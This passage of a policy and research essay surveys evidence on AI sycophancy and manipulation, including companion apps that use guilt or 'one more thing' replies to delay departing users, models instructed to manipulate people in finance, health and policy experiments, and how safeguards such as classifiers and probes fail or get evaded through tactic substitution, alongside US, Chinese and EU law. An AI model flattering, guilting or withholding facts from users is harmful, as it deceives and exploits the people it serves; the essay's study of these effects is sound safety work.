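These numbers don't isolate the effect of sycophancy. In the live conversations, the "non-sycophantic" model had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, and no group talked to a balanced adviser or to nobody at all. The experiment therefore shows only the difference between the effects of the two kinds of advice, and some of that difference may come from the critical model persuading people to feel guilty. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts either, so feeling more in the right wasn't necessarily a mistake.

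Both experiments measured what participants thought of their own conduct and what they said they intended to do. Neither tested reasoning, although an exploratory analysis of the live conversations comes close. The sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, so users had less to weigh. They don't seem to have noticed the omission, since they called the sycophantic model "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the critical one. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, neither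 a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed the effect.

Sycophantic chatbots don't necessarily entrench people in their views. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 decision tasks. The model was measurably sycophantic, favouring considerations that supported the user's initial leaning and using flattering language. Yet on average its advice moved choices away from those leanings, which the vast majority of experts surveyed for the study had failed to predict. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect. Schwardmann's explanation is that the advice was informative enough to outweigh the flattery.

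Both sets of results are consistent with more sycophancy leaving people closer to what they already thought. Schwardmann's participants didn't prefer a more sycophantic adviser, whereas those of Cheng and colleagues did, but only over an adviser that told them they had behaved badly. Most people would probably rate that adviser lower, whatever they think of flattery. Moving away from a first leaning doesn't always lead to a better decision, since the first leaning is sometimes correct.

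### Values of one's own

A fifteen-minute laboratory conversation is unlikely to change what someone cares about, so evidence about values has to come from ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues had Claude models classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked mainly for the *potential* to disempower, because a transcript rarely shows a person's real values. For values, this potential arose when users let the chatbot make moral judgements for them. In the worst cases, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the users' accounts, and told users to leave them. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and seldom disputed them.

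Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on health, and under 1% on software development. The potential to distort beliefs usually came from sycophantic validation and rarely from fabrication.

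The amount of actual harm behind these figures is uncertain. The researchers counted harm only if the same transcript contained a sign of it, such as regret or an action taken on a false belief. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some people had sent partners or relatives a message the chatbot wrote, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases for value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because someone whose values have shifted has no obvious reason to complain.

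The classification was also fairly rough. Over 95% of the automated ratings fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but this means a "mild" rating counted as a match for a "moderate" one, and the 8% figure depends on the boundary between those two levels. Much of what the study counted also isn't manipulation. A man who asks for a ready-made break-up message and gets one has delegated a choice he might have done better to make himself, but nobody tricked him into it.

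### Leaving, and deciding alone

A person who says goodbye has decided to end the conversation, and a system can interfere with her acting on that decision. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this.

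To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion called Jessie for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. When Jessie simply said goodbye back, people stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When Jessie replied that she wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics, which included acting needy and pretending to grab the person's arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

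This change in behaviour was measured directly, and enjoyment wasn't why people stayed. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. In about 75% of 250 conversations where people wrote back, they said again that they were leaving, so part of what an app's owner would record as engagement was people trying to get away. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

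A further 1,137 participants read a single exchange and rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. But they did not object to every tactic they recognised. The arm-grab raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale, while for "one more thing", which had held people longest, it was 43.

An extra 80 seconds is a small harm, and it doesn't show that anyone became dependent. The evidence is thinnest for this fourth part of autonomy. Cheng and colleagues use "dependence" in their title, but their evidence for it is mostly ratings of trust and willingness to use the model again, collected once. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked whether to shower or eat first, and they found more signs of actual harm where reliance was heavier. But people in crisis may rely on a chatbot because they are already struggling. Ye and colleagues cite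 work by Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025) in which sycophantic interactions impaired task performance and learning. That is closer to the relevant question of how well people manage on their own afterwards.

### If the person approves

People are sometimes glad of an influence that bypassed their reasoning. A man might ask a chatbot to shame him whenever he mentions cigarettes, and thank it a year later. In the 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed theories on which a desire is a person's own if she endorses having it when she reflects. If that is right, someone who later understands an influence and is content with it doesn't seem to have been wronged. An outsider who insists that she was is substituting his judgement for hers, which seems hard to reconcile with defending her autonomy.

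But the influence may have produced the approval. If the woman with the house is asked whether she minds having become unsentimental, she will answer as an unsentimental person. Sharma and colleagues have some evidence that this happens. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower got more thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. In the main sample, most users who had adopted a false belief went on believing it. Ratings were well below average where people had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, but this result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases.

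This reply needs limits, though, because parents, teachers and friends also shape the standards by which people approve of things, and if shaped approval never counted, nobody's would. Dworkin dealt with this by requiring that the reflection itself be free of manipulation and deception. In practice, approval should count for more if the person knows what the influence was and how it worked, judges it by standards she held beforehand, and does so away from the system. The smoker meets all three conditions, but the woman with the house judges by a standard the chatbot gave her, and the users with false beliefs don't know what happened to them.

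Researchers could test this with little extra work. Cheng and colleagues told the people in the live conversations that the model's stance had been assigned, and Sabour and colleagues revealed their study's purpose and the best options. Both teams had collected their ratings before these disclosures. Asking the same questions again afterwards would have shown how much of the approval remained.

### What a measure of autonomy would need

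Many studies of persuasion, including those on politics and the large Google DeepMind study, measure how much people's beliefs or choices change. These changes are a poor guide to autonomy because good advice causes them too. In a study by Sabour and colleagues, people using a neutral assistant switched to the best option in 31.7% of financial cases. Manipulation can also succeed without changing a belief or choice, as when a chatbot reassures someone about a mistaken view they were about to check.

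A better measure would compare people who discussed a decision with a manipulative assistant to people who discussed the same decision with an honest one, and would test each part of autonomy separately. To test whether people are informed, researchers could quiz them on the facts that matter, including any the assistant left out. To test how people weigh information, researchers could supply an omitted fact afterwards and see whether people revise their choice, or vary the quality of the arguments and see whether strong ones persuade more than weak ones, as they should if a person's judgement is working.

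To test whether manipulation has affected a person's values, researchers would need a record of what she cared about before the first conversation, which they could compare with her decisions weeks later. To test its effect on her independence, they would need to observe a similar decision that she makes later without the assistant. Sharma and colleagues call for some of the methods these tests would need, including user interviews, analysis across many sessions and randomised trials.

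The quiz, like a test for omissions, would need new questions for every domain. The test with strong and weak arguments could keep the same design in finance, medicine and politics, but someone who knows the subject would still have to identify the strong arguments.

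## Safeguards by mechanism and safeguards by domain

A safeguard by mechanism targets what produces manipulation or makes it work, regardless of the subject of the conversation. One example is training a chatbot not to flatter anyone. A safeguard by domain sets rules for one subject area, as when a regulator forbids financial advisers from recommending a fund without asking about the customer's savings. People also talk to chatbots about subjects no regulator has written rules for, such as a quarrel with a sister, where a safeguard by mechanism may be their only protection.

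### Where a safeguard can act

El-Sayed and colleagues use "mechanism" in a footnote to mean a psychological process that explains how people think or behave, but in their map of mechanisms they use it to mean a feature of the model, such as its ability to personalise. A safeguard that limits personalisation changes the model but not the listener's psychology, so it helps to distinguish these meanings and to subdivide the model features further.

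Suppose a chatbot tells a man he is right to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets because he knows his own body. The model may have learned to agree with people because judges gave agreeable answers higher scores during preference training. A safeguard at the level of the training incentive changes the scores, for instance by adding an automated judge that marks down manipulative replies. The model's activations may also carry some trace that the advice is wrong while it writes. At the level of the internal representation, the safeguard is a probe that looks for this trace.

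The compliment about knowing his own body is the tactic in the text, and a classifier can look for it in the finished reply. El-Sayed and colleagues report that Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. Finally, the weakness in the listener is that the man dislikes the tablets and enjoys hearing that he knows best. A safeguard at this level could warn him about flattery, or make him wait a day before a pharmacy app cancels his prescription.

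The same tool can work at more than one level. A company can use a text classifier to block replies before they reach the user, without changing the model. It can also use the classifier to score replies during training, which changes the model but can teach it to give compliments that the classifier misses.

El-Sayed and colleagues describe weaknesses in each approach. Human judges may like manipulation, so training on their ratings can reward the behaviour it was supposed to remove. Attackers can get round classifiers built from a handful of examples. Reading a model's internals doesn't require anyone to recognise manipulation in the text, so it could in principle keep working after manipulation becomes too subtle for human judges. However, the lie detectors available in 2024 had serious limitations.

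### What it means for a safeguard to transfer

Suppose a company builds a flattery detector from English conversations in which one model advises adults about shares. At least five things could then change:

- The subject: the same model flatters people about their medicines.
- The task: the subject is still shares, but the model is rewriting a fund's brochure instead of answering questions.
- The tactic: the model stops paying compliments and starts using guilt.
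- The population: the users are 14 years old, or 80, or write in Hindi.
- The model: a competitor's chatbot has its own style of flattery.

If the detector handles one of these changes, that is weak evidence that it will handle the others. It might recognise praise for someone's "instinct for medicine" because it resembles praise for an "instinct for markets", and still miss every guilt trip about shares. If the company sells the detector to the owner of a companion app for teenagers, all five may change at once, and a failure wouldn't show which change caused it.

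The level of a safeguard affects which change is most likely to break it. Warnings and delays are particularly likely to fail with a new population. El-Sayed and colleagues list several factors that affect how easily people are persuaded, including age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of a message. Probes are more vulnerable to a change of model, because models store information differently and engineers usually have to rebuild the probe. Preference training changes only the model being trained, so engineers can reuse the method on another model but have to repeat the training.

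Transfer is also a matter of degree. A safeguard built for finance might halve the rate of manipulative replies there and reduce it by a fifth in medicine. A hospital would have little reason to commission a medical safeguard that reduced the rate by only a quarter. But if one could reduce it by two thirds, relying on the financial safeguard would be a poor decision, even though that safeguard did transfer.

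### The argument for acting on process

El-Sayed and colleagues give five reasons for targeting the process of manipulation as well as its outcomes: chatbots can adapt over long conversations, people largely agree that manipulation is wrong, fewer outside causes interfere with the process, harm from the process is likely to lead to bad decisions, and technology companies have mostly neglected the process.

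These are good reasons to study process harm, but none of them shows that a safeguard built in one domain will work in another. Someone could accept all five and still want a separate safeguard against manipulation for finance, medicine and politics. Getting from a common problem to a common safeguard takes a longer argument, with five premises:

1. The same tactics recur across domains.
2. The recurring tactics have common causes.
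3. A safeguard against a common cause works in domains where nobody built or tuned it.
4. The model does not replace a suppressed tactic with another one.
5. When a model uses fewer tactics, people suffer less harm.

The easiest part to check is whether tactics recur across domains. Researchers would have to label conversations in several domains by the same definitions and compare the rates. Tactics would not recur if models used flattery in conversations about health but relied on omission when selling funds. If researchers found guilt trips in both domains, they would still need to check whether these were similar enough for one safeguard to stop both.

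To test for common causes, researchers have to change a suspected cause and measure the effect in several domains at once. If rewarding agreement less made a model less flattering about essays but not about investments, something else must be producing the flattery about investments. This could easily happen, because different products may flatter people for different reasons. A health chatbot may do so because raters preferred flattering answers, while a bank's assistant may do so because its system prompt includes an instruction to, which changing the ratings would not remove.

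A safeguard can fail to transfer even when manipulation has the same cause across domains. A model penalized for flattering investors may learn only not to compliment people on their investments. A clear improvement in the domain used for training and none in the others, compared with a copy of the model that never had the extra training, would refute the third premise.

Substitution is harder to rule out because a narrow test would record it as a success. If a model replaces compliments with selective facts, the amount of flattery falls as the developers hoped. To detect substitution, testers must check whether tactics the designers did not have in mind, especially omission, became more common. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a related possibility, the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to avoid a behaviour makes that behaviour easier to bring out with the right prompt. They think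 it is unclear how large the effect is. If it occurs, the right prompt would bring back the old tactic, and a test that used only ordinary prompts would miss it.

The last premise would be false if people made equally bad decisions after the tactics had become rarer. This is plausible, because in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, assistants with a hidden incentive did about as much damage whether or not they had a set of psychological strategies. Someone who cares about process harm might count the decline in tactics as an improvement in itself, but finding fewer tactics in transcripts isn't enough to show that process harm has fallen.

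All five premises can be only partly true, and the resulting losses add up. Suppose a safeguard removes 60% of manipulative replies in finance but only 30% in medicine. If the model replaces 10 of every 30 removed medical replies with manipulative ones that use another tactic, there are only 20 fewer manipulative replies per 100. If those 20 were only half as harmful as the average manipulative reply, total harm falls by 10%. A company might still want that reduction if extending the safeguard to medicine costs almost nothing, but it shouldn't advertise the 60% figure for medicine.

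Safeguards on the listener's side can transfer across domains even if manipulation has no common cause inside the model, but only if people have similar weaknesses in each domain. For example, a one-day delay before a large money transfer gives a customer time to recover from flattery, guilt or a false deadline, regardless of why the model used it. The delay doesn't protect against a lie that is just as convincing the next day.

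### The case for domain rules

The main advantage of domain rules is that they need almost none of those premises. A rule against false statements about a fund's losses applies whether the falsehood came from preference training, a system prompt or a simple mistake, so regulators don't have to know why the model said it. The rule applies just as well to a tactic nobody has seen before.

They do need a standard of truth, and many regulated domains have one. In the EU, a company can generally make a health claim about a food or supplement only if the claim is on a list of authorised claims, although many plant products have a transitional exception. The seller of a magnesium supplement may state that magnesium contributes to a reduction in tiredness and fatigue, but not that it cures insomnia. An inspector with no theory of manipulation can check the seller's words against the list. A tactic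 classifier can't tell the permitted sentence from the forbidden one, because both sound equally calm and factual.

Domain rules can also create duties towards a particular person. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm that gives someone personal investment advice must ask about her knowledge, finances, aims and ability to bear losses, and may recommend only what suits her. This rule covers some omissions that are hard to detect from the text alone. For example, an adviser breaks it by recommending an unsuitable fund to a customer who needs her money next spring, even if he describes the fund accurately. The customer also knows whom to complain about. But when a safeguard against a training incentive fails, it may be unclear whether the model's developer, the company that deployed it or the author of the system prompt is responsible.

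The setting also affects what counts as undue pressure. A solicitor who warns a client that her right to appeal expires on Friday is doing his job, and an estate agent may mention a second bidder if there is one. "I'll miss you" is ordinary from a friend but more troubling from an app whose owner earns more when people keep using it. El-Sayed and colleagues accept much of this, writing that views of acceptable persuasion vary between contexts, audiences and individuals, and describing political, legal and financial settings as particularly sensitive.

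Google DeepMind has drawn a similar conclusion about testing. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, which announces the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, King (2026) writes that a model's success in one domain did not predict its success in another, and that this supports testing in specific high-stakes settings. This is a good reason to test in each domain, but a weaker reason to build a separate safeguard for each one. A model could persuade people more easily about money than about health, and one change to its training could still reduce both effects.

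Domain rules work best when it is clear which domain a conversation belongs to. In one conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, a woman might ask why she is always tired, whether to leave her job and whether she can live on her pension. The rules on health claims and investment advice each cover part of that conversation, but neither covers the advice about her job. It is also unclear when general information about pensions becomes personal advice, which a human adviser's job title and contract would usually settle.

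### Laws on companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are hard to define by topic because people can talk to them about anything, so the laws define this domain by the kind of relationship the conversations have in common.

California's first law on the subject began as an attempt to regulate a mechanism. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July version of the bill, treats sycophancy as the chief concern about these chatbots. That version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines compelling, and from encouraging more use. The law that the governor approved in October, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), contains neither clause.

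The enacted law requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law has no clause on flattery, guilt or other manipulative tactics, but it is easier to enforce than the July version would have been. An inspector can check whether a notice appeared after three hours, whereas a ban on "encouraging" more use is harder to apply because a chatbot can do that simply by being helpful.

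New York made similar choices. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) sets out the duty to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. *Notifications* (2025), the next section of the same statute, requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must come at the start of an interaction (but no more than once a day) and at least every three hours in a long one. Unlike California's reminders, this applies to adults too. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards* (2025).

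California went further in September 2026 with Senate Bill 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that his parents sued OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill. The law replaces the earlier duties towards known minors with a much longer list. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that operators must establish how old users are or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child's account has no push notifications and is limited to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Lasting memory of past conversations is also off by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading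 AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* adds that operators must carry out annual risk assessments and undergo independent child safety audits, the first such audit requirement in the country.

Adam's Law covers a single domain, but some of its provisions are safeguards by mechanism. Turning off memory reduces personalisation whatever the child is talking about. A two-hour limit reduces the child's exposure to every manipulative tactic, but also to the chatbot's good advice. Neither measure requires anyone to decide whether a particular reply was manipulative.

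China's rules regulate manipulation more directly. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services came into force on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by a law firm, shows rules at several levels:

- Providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce addiction. This is a rule about incentives.
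- They may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful interests. This is a rule about tactics.
- They must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not hold the user there by continuing the conversation. That would cover the delayed farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.
- They must remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use, which is a safeguard on the listener's side.

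The Measures don't define psychological manipulation or an unreasonable decision, so much depends on how officials interpret them. The rule on sycophancy is also ambiguous. In City-Yuwa's translation, providers may not cater to users so excessively that they induce dependence or addiction and damage the users' real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists excessive catering, dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives. On that reading, excessive flattery would be a violation by itself, whereas City-Yuwa's version would also require showing the consequences.

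China's fines are modest. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, and that maximum is less than $30,000. Fines at New York's maximum rate would exceed that amount in about two days. Chinese authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much greater threat to a large company.

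*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of the Measures with the New York and California laws. It argues that American law treats the chatbot as a neutral tool and leaves the relationship to the user except in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese law assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. This contrast fits the 2025 American laws well, but not Adam's Law, which restricts ordinary use by children before anything has gone wrong. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and argues that mental state should count too. A lonely adult with depression, for example, may need more protection than a cheerful 70-year-old.

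None of these laws is a general safeguard against manipulation. California's definition excludes chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, and China's Measures exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. A shop's assistant could therefore use a guilt trip that China forbids companion chatbots to use. In China, a companion service that gives health or financial advice also has to comply with the separate rules for those fields.

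### Rules that combine the two

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain techniques in every domain. An earlier draft mentioned only "subliminal" techniques. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* argued that this wording would prohibit very little, citing a meta-analysis in which subliminal stimuli had a small, statistically insignificant effect. The adopted text also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.

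A prohibited technique breaks the rule only if it materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion app's "one more thing" would probably fall short of that threshold. The opinion piece proposed that the list of harms include harm to a person's time and autonomy. This would have brought the Act much closer to prohibiting process harm, but the adopted article mentions neither time nor autonomy.

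Some policies for AI developers also combine a general description of manipulation with a high threshold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Google DeepMind has added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous abilities. According to King, this level concerns models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The threshold is meant for organised misuse, so it isn't well suited to a chatbot that praises everyone's essays because its users like praise.

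OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is closer to a pure rule about process. Its 2025 versions told models not to steer users to pursue the models' own agenda, and counted selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts as steering. The rule therefore covers cherry-picking even when no harm follows. But a written rule is only the start of a safeguard. OpenAI still has to train the model to follow it in every domain, which again raises the question of whether that training transfers from one domain to another.

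### One assistant, two products

A shopping app in an EU country could plausibly have an assistant that earns a commission on what it recommends. In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, Kopp (2026) surveyed nine technology companies and judged that seven were confirmed or likely to be putting advertising in AI chats, using chats to target advertising, or both. Kopp argues that existing rules assume people can recognise an advertisement, which they may not do when it comes as advice from an assistant they trust.

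In March, the maker of a magnesium supplement pays the app. A woman tells the assistant that she is tired all day, snores loudly and sometimes wakes up gasping. It replies that she clearly researches her health more carefully than most people, that magnesium cures insomnia, and that magnesium contributes to a reduction in tiredness and fatigue. It doesn't mention that loud snoring and waking up gasping can be signs of sleep apnoea, or that she should see a doctor.

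In June, an investment firm pays the app to promote a fund. The same woman mentions that she has €20,000 for a new roof, which she must pay for next spring. The assistant tells her that she clearly understands money better than most people, that the fund has never had a losing year, and that it returned 9% last year. The 9% is correct, but the fund lost money two years ago. The assistant doesn't warn her that if the fund loses value before spring, she could be unable to pay the roofer.

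A classifier trained on supplement conversations to detect flattery and pressure would catch the compliment in March and probably the one in June, since they are nearly the same sentence. It would miss both false claims and both omissions. The rules on health claims and investment advice produce almost the opposite result, as the table shows. The table is for a case where the conversation about the fund counts as personal investment advice and the app has the licence this requires.

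| What the assistant does | Tactic classifier | Health-claim rules | Investment-advice rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters her judgement | Catches it for both products | Miss it | Probably miss it |
| States a falsehood | Misses it for both products | Catch the claim about insomnia | Catch the claim about losing years |
| Leaves out what matters to her | Misses it for both products | Miss the signs of sleep apnoea | Catch the unsuitable recommendation |
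| Mentions a genuine deadline | May wrongly block it | Allow it | Allow it |
| Describes weak evidence that magnesium helps sleep, with its limits | Allows it | Block it | Do not apply |

The health-claim rules control what the seller may say about magnesium, but don't require the assistant to consider why this woman is tired. The investment rules, by contrast, require the adviser to find out about her circumstances. A regulator could give health assistants the same kind of duty, so the gap in March is a fault in these particular rules and not in domain rules generally.

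Each safeguard also blocks useful information. A few small trials suggest that magnesium may help older people fall asleep a little sooner, and an honest assistant might mention them while explaining that the evidence is poor. But the claim isn't on the authorised list, so the app can't use it to sell the supplement. The approved sentence about tiredness would probably tell the user less. An investment firm worried about giving unlicensed advice might have its assistant refuse even to explain a fund's fees.

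The classifier would raise more false alarms in June, because tax allowances and subscription periods make genuine deadlines more common in finance. Suppose it flags 80% of messages that mention a genuine deadline. If 10 in every 1,000 supplement messages mention one, it wrongly flags 8, but if 100 in every 1,000 messages about funds do, it wrongly flags 80. The classifier itself has not changed, but the owner might switch it off in June because customers keep missing useful reminders.

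The companion laws in California and China would probably not apply to a shopping assistant. Article 5 would cover the compliments only if they were part of a technique that impaired the woman's decision, and a €15 bottle of tablets is unlikely to do significant harm unless it delays her diagnosis. Losing part of the money for her roof is a stronger case of significant harm. Article 5 could therefore apply to the June conversation but not the March one, even though it covers the same techniques in both.

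A direct comparison of the two approaches could use much the same design. Researchers would give one model both hidden sales goals and randomly assign people to a version with no safeguard, a tactic safeguard built only on supplement conversations, the domain rules for each product, or both the tactic safeguard and the domain rules. They would measure what people understood and chose, and how often each safeguard blocked accurate advice. If the tactic safeguard improved decisions about the fund almost as much as decisions about the supplement, even when the investment rules were already in place, that would be good evidence that it protects people in domains it wasn't built for.

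## Whether manipulation in one setting predicts manipulation in another

A safeguard is more likely to transfer between domains if manipulation in one domain predicts manipulation in another. The prediction could be about efficacy (whether a model that can talk people into a risky fund can also talk them into a supplement) or propensity (whether the model that misleads buyers most often also lies most in a negotiation). The evidence so far is discouraging on both, but weaker than the headline results suggest.

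### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants rated their opinion or preference from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated it again. About a third talked to a model told to manipulate them with specific tactics. Another third talked to a model told only to win them over to one side without revealing this goal. The rest turned over six static cards that also favoured one side.

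In public policy, the topics were national issues, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments. In finance, participants divided a hypothetical sum (1,000 dollars in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves 30% of users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. Participants could then act on their choice in two ways. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up or risk part of their bonus payment.

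The researchers report most results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 people strengthened their original preference after talking to the model told to manipulate and 328 didn't, which gives odds of 0.96. With the cards, 99 did and 489 didn't, which gives odds of 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76, where 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards. This ratio can make the difference seem larger than the percentages do. With the model, 49% of people strengthened their preference, about three times the 17% who did with the cards.

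In the table, the first number in each cell is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model given only a goal. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome compared with the cards | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing leaning | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Switched sides | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
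| Took a first step | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The conversations influenced people much more than the cards did in finance, and by a smaller margin in public policy. In health, the model given only a goal strengthened people's preferences less than the cards did. Effects on behaviour were smaller than effects on belief, even in finance, where 62% of people staked money after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 52% of those who had seen the cards.

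Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. In health and public policy, the Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to take a first step or commit money. A company that measured only beliefs would therefore have underestimated the model's effect on what these participants did.

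### Why the domains are hard to compare

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that none of the three domains strongly predicts the others. The odds ratios seem to support this, but they depend as much on the cards as on the model, and the cards were unusually effective in health.

The health cards imitated reviews by members of a focus group, one of whom wrote that a sleeping tablet had knocked him out in 15 minutes. The finance cards summarised the views of analysts. On their own, the health cards strengthened the existing leanings of 58% of people, compared with 47% for the policy cards and 17% for the finance cards. This left the health model much less room to improve on its cards.

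Without the comparison, the order of the domains changes. The model told to manipulate strengthened 59% of existing leanings in health, 56% in public policy and 49% in finance, so finance had the lowest raw rate despite having the highest odds ratio. If the health conversations were compared with the finance cards, their odds ratio would be about 7 instead of 1.04. This shows how much the result depends on the comparison, though 7 isn't a better estimate, because preferring a supplement and dividing up a sum of money are different tasks. Finance still ranks first among people who began on the opposite side. The model persuaded 65% of them to switch sides in finance, 55% in health and about 49% in public policy.

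The chatbot may also have performed worse in health than in the other domains. On a five-point scale, participants rated the knowledge of the model given only a goal at 2.8 in health, 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in public policy, and they found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in guardrails on health topics kept it close to the information in its instructions. If so, an existing domain safeguard partly explains the low odds ratios in health, and those ratios are weak evidence of how easily people can be manipulated about their health.

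Efficacy in these experiments also includes the effect of rational persuasion. Someone who moves money into the steady fund after hearing that young technology companies often go bankrupt may have reasoned well. The researchers suggest that the model did so well in finance partly because people could discuss technical details with it, which static cards don't allow. That would make conversation more useful in finance without making manipulation work any better there.

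Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in public policy, so nobody knows whether Gemini appealed to guilt more often in the health conversations than in the financial ones, or whether those appeals worked better in either. Different results by domain therefore don't prove that a given tactic works differently by domain. King's statement that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another is also hard to establish with a single model. To test it, researchers would need to test many models in all three domains and see whether those that did best in finance also did best in health.

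### Three times the tactics, much the same effect

In public policy, 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate contained at least one of the eight tactics, compared with 8.8% from the model given only a goal. An automated judge produced these rates, and it was much more accurate on clear cases than on borderline ones. The extra tactics made almost no difference to the participants. The model told to manipulate strengthened 56% of leanings and persuaded 40% of people to agree to sign a petition, compared with 55% and 39% for the other model. About 15% of people in each group gave money. None of these differences between the models was significant.

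The other domains complicate this result. In health, 55% of opponents switched sides after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 41% for the model given only a goal. In finance, the model told to manipulate was better at strengthening preferences (49% versus 42%). But without a count of manipulative tactics, these differences can't be attributed to them. The model given only a goal was also told not to deceive people or invent misinformation, so some of the other model's advantage may have come from false claims. In health, people also found the model told to manipulate more knowledgeable and helpful, and it may simply have been less constrained.

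Individual tactics had mixed correlations with belief change. In conversations about public policy, people changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on the people and media they relied on. No tactic correlated significantly with behaviour. These are correlations within conversations, so the cause could run the other way. For example, a model might try guilt after someone has resisted its first arguments. Guilt would then look ineffective because the model used it on the people who were hardest to persuade.

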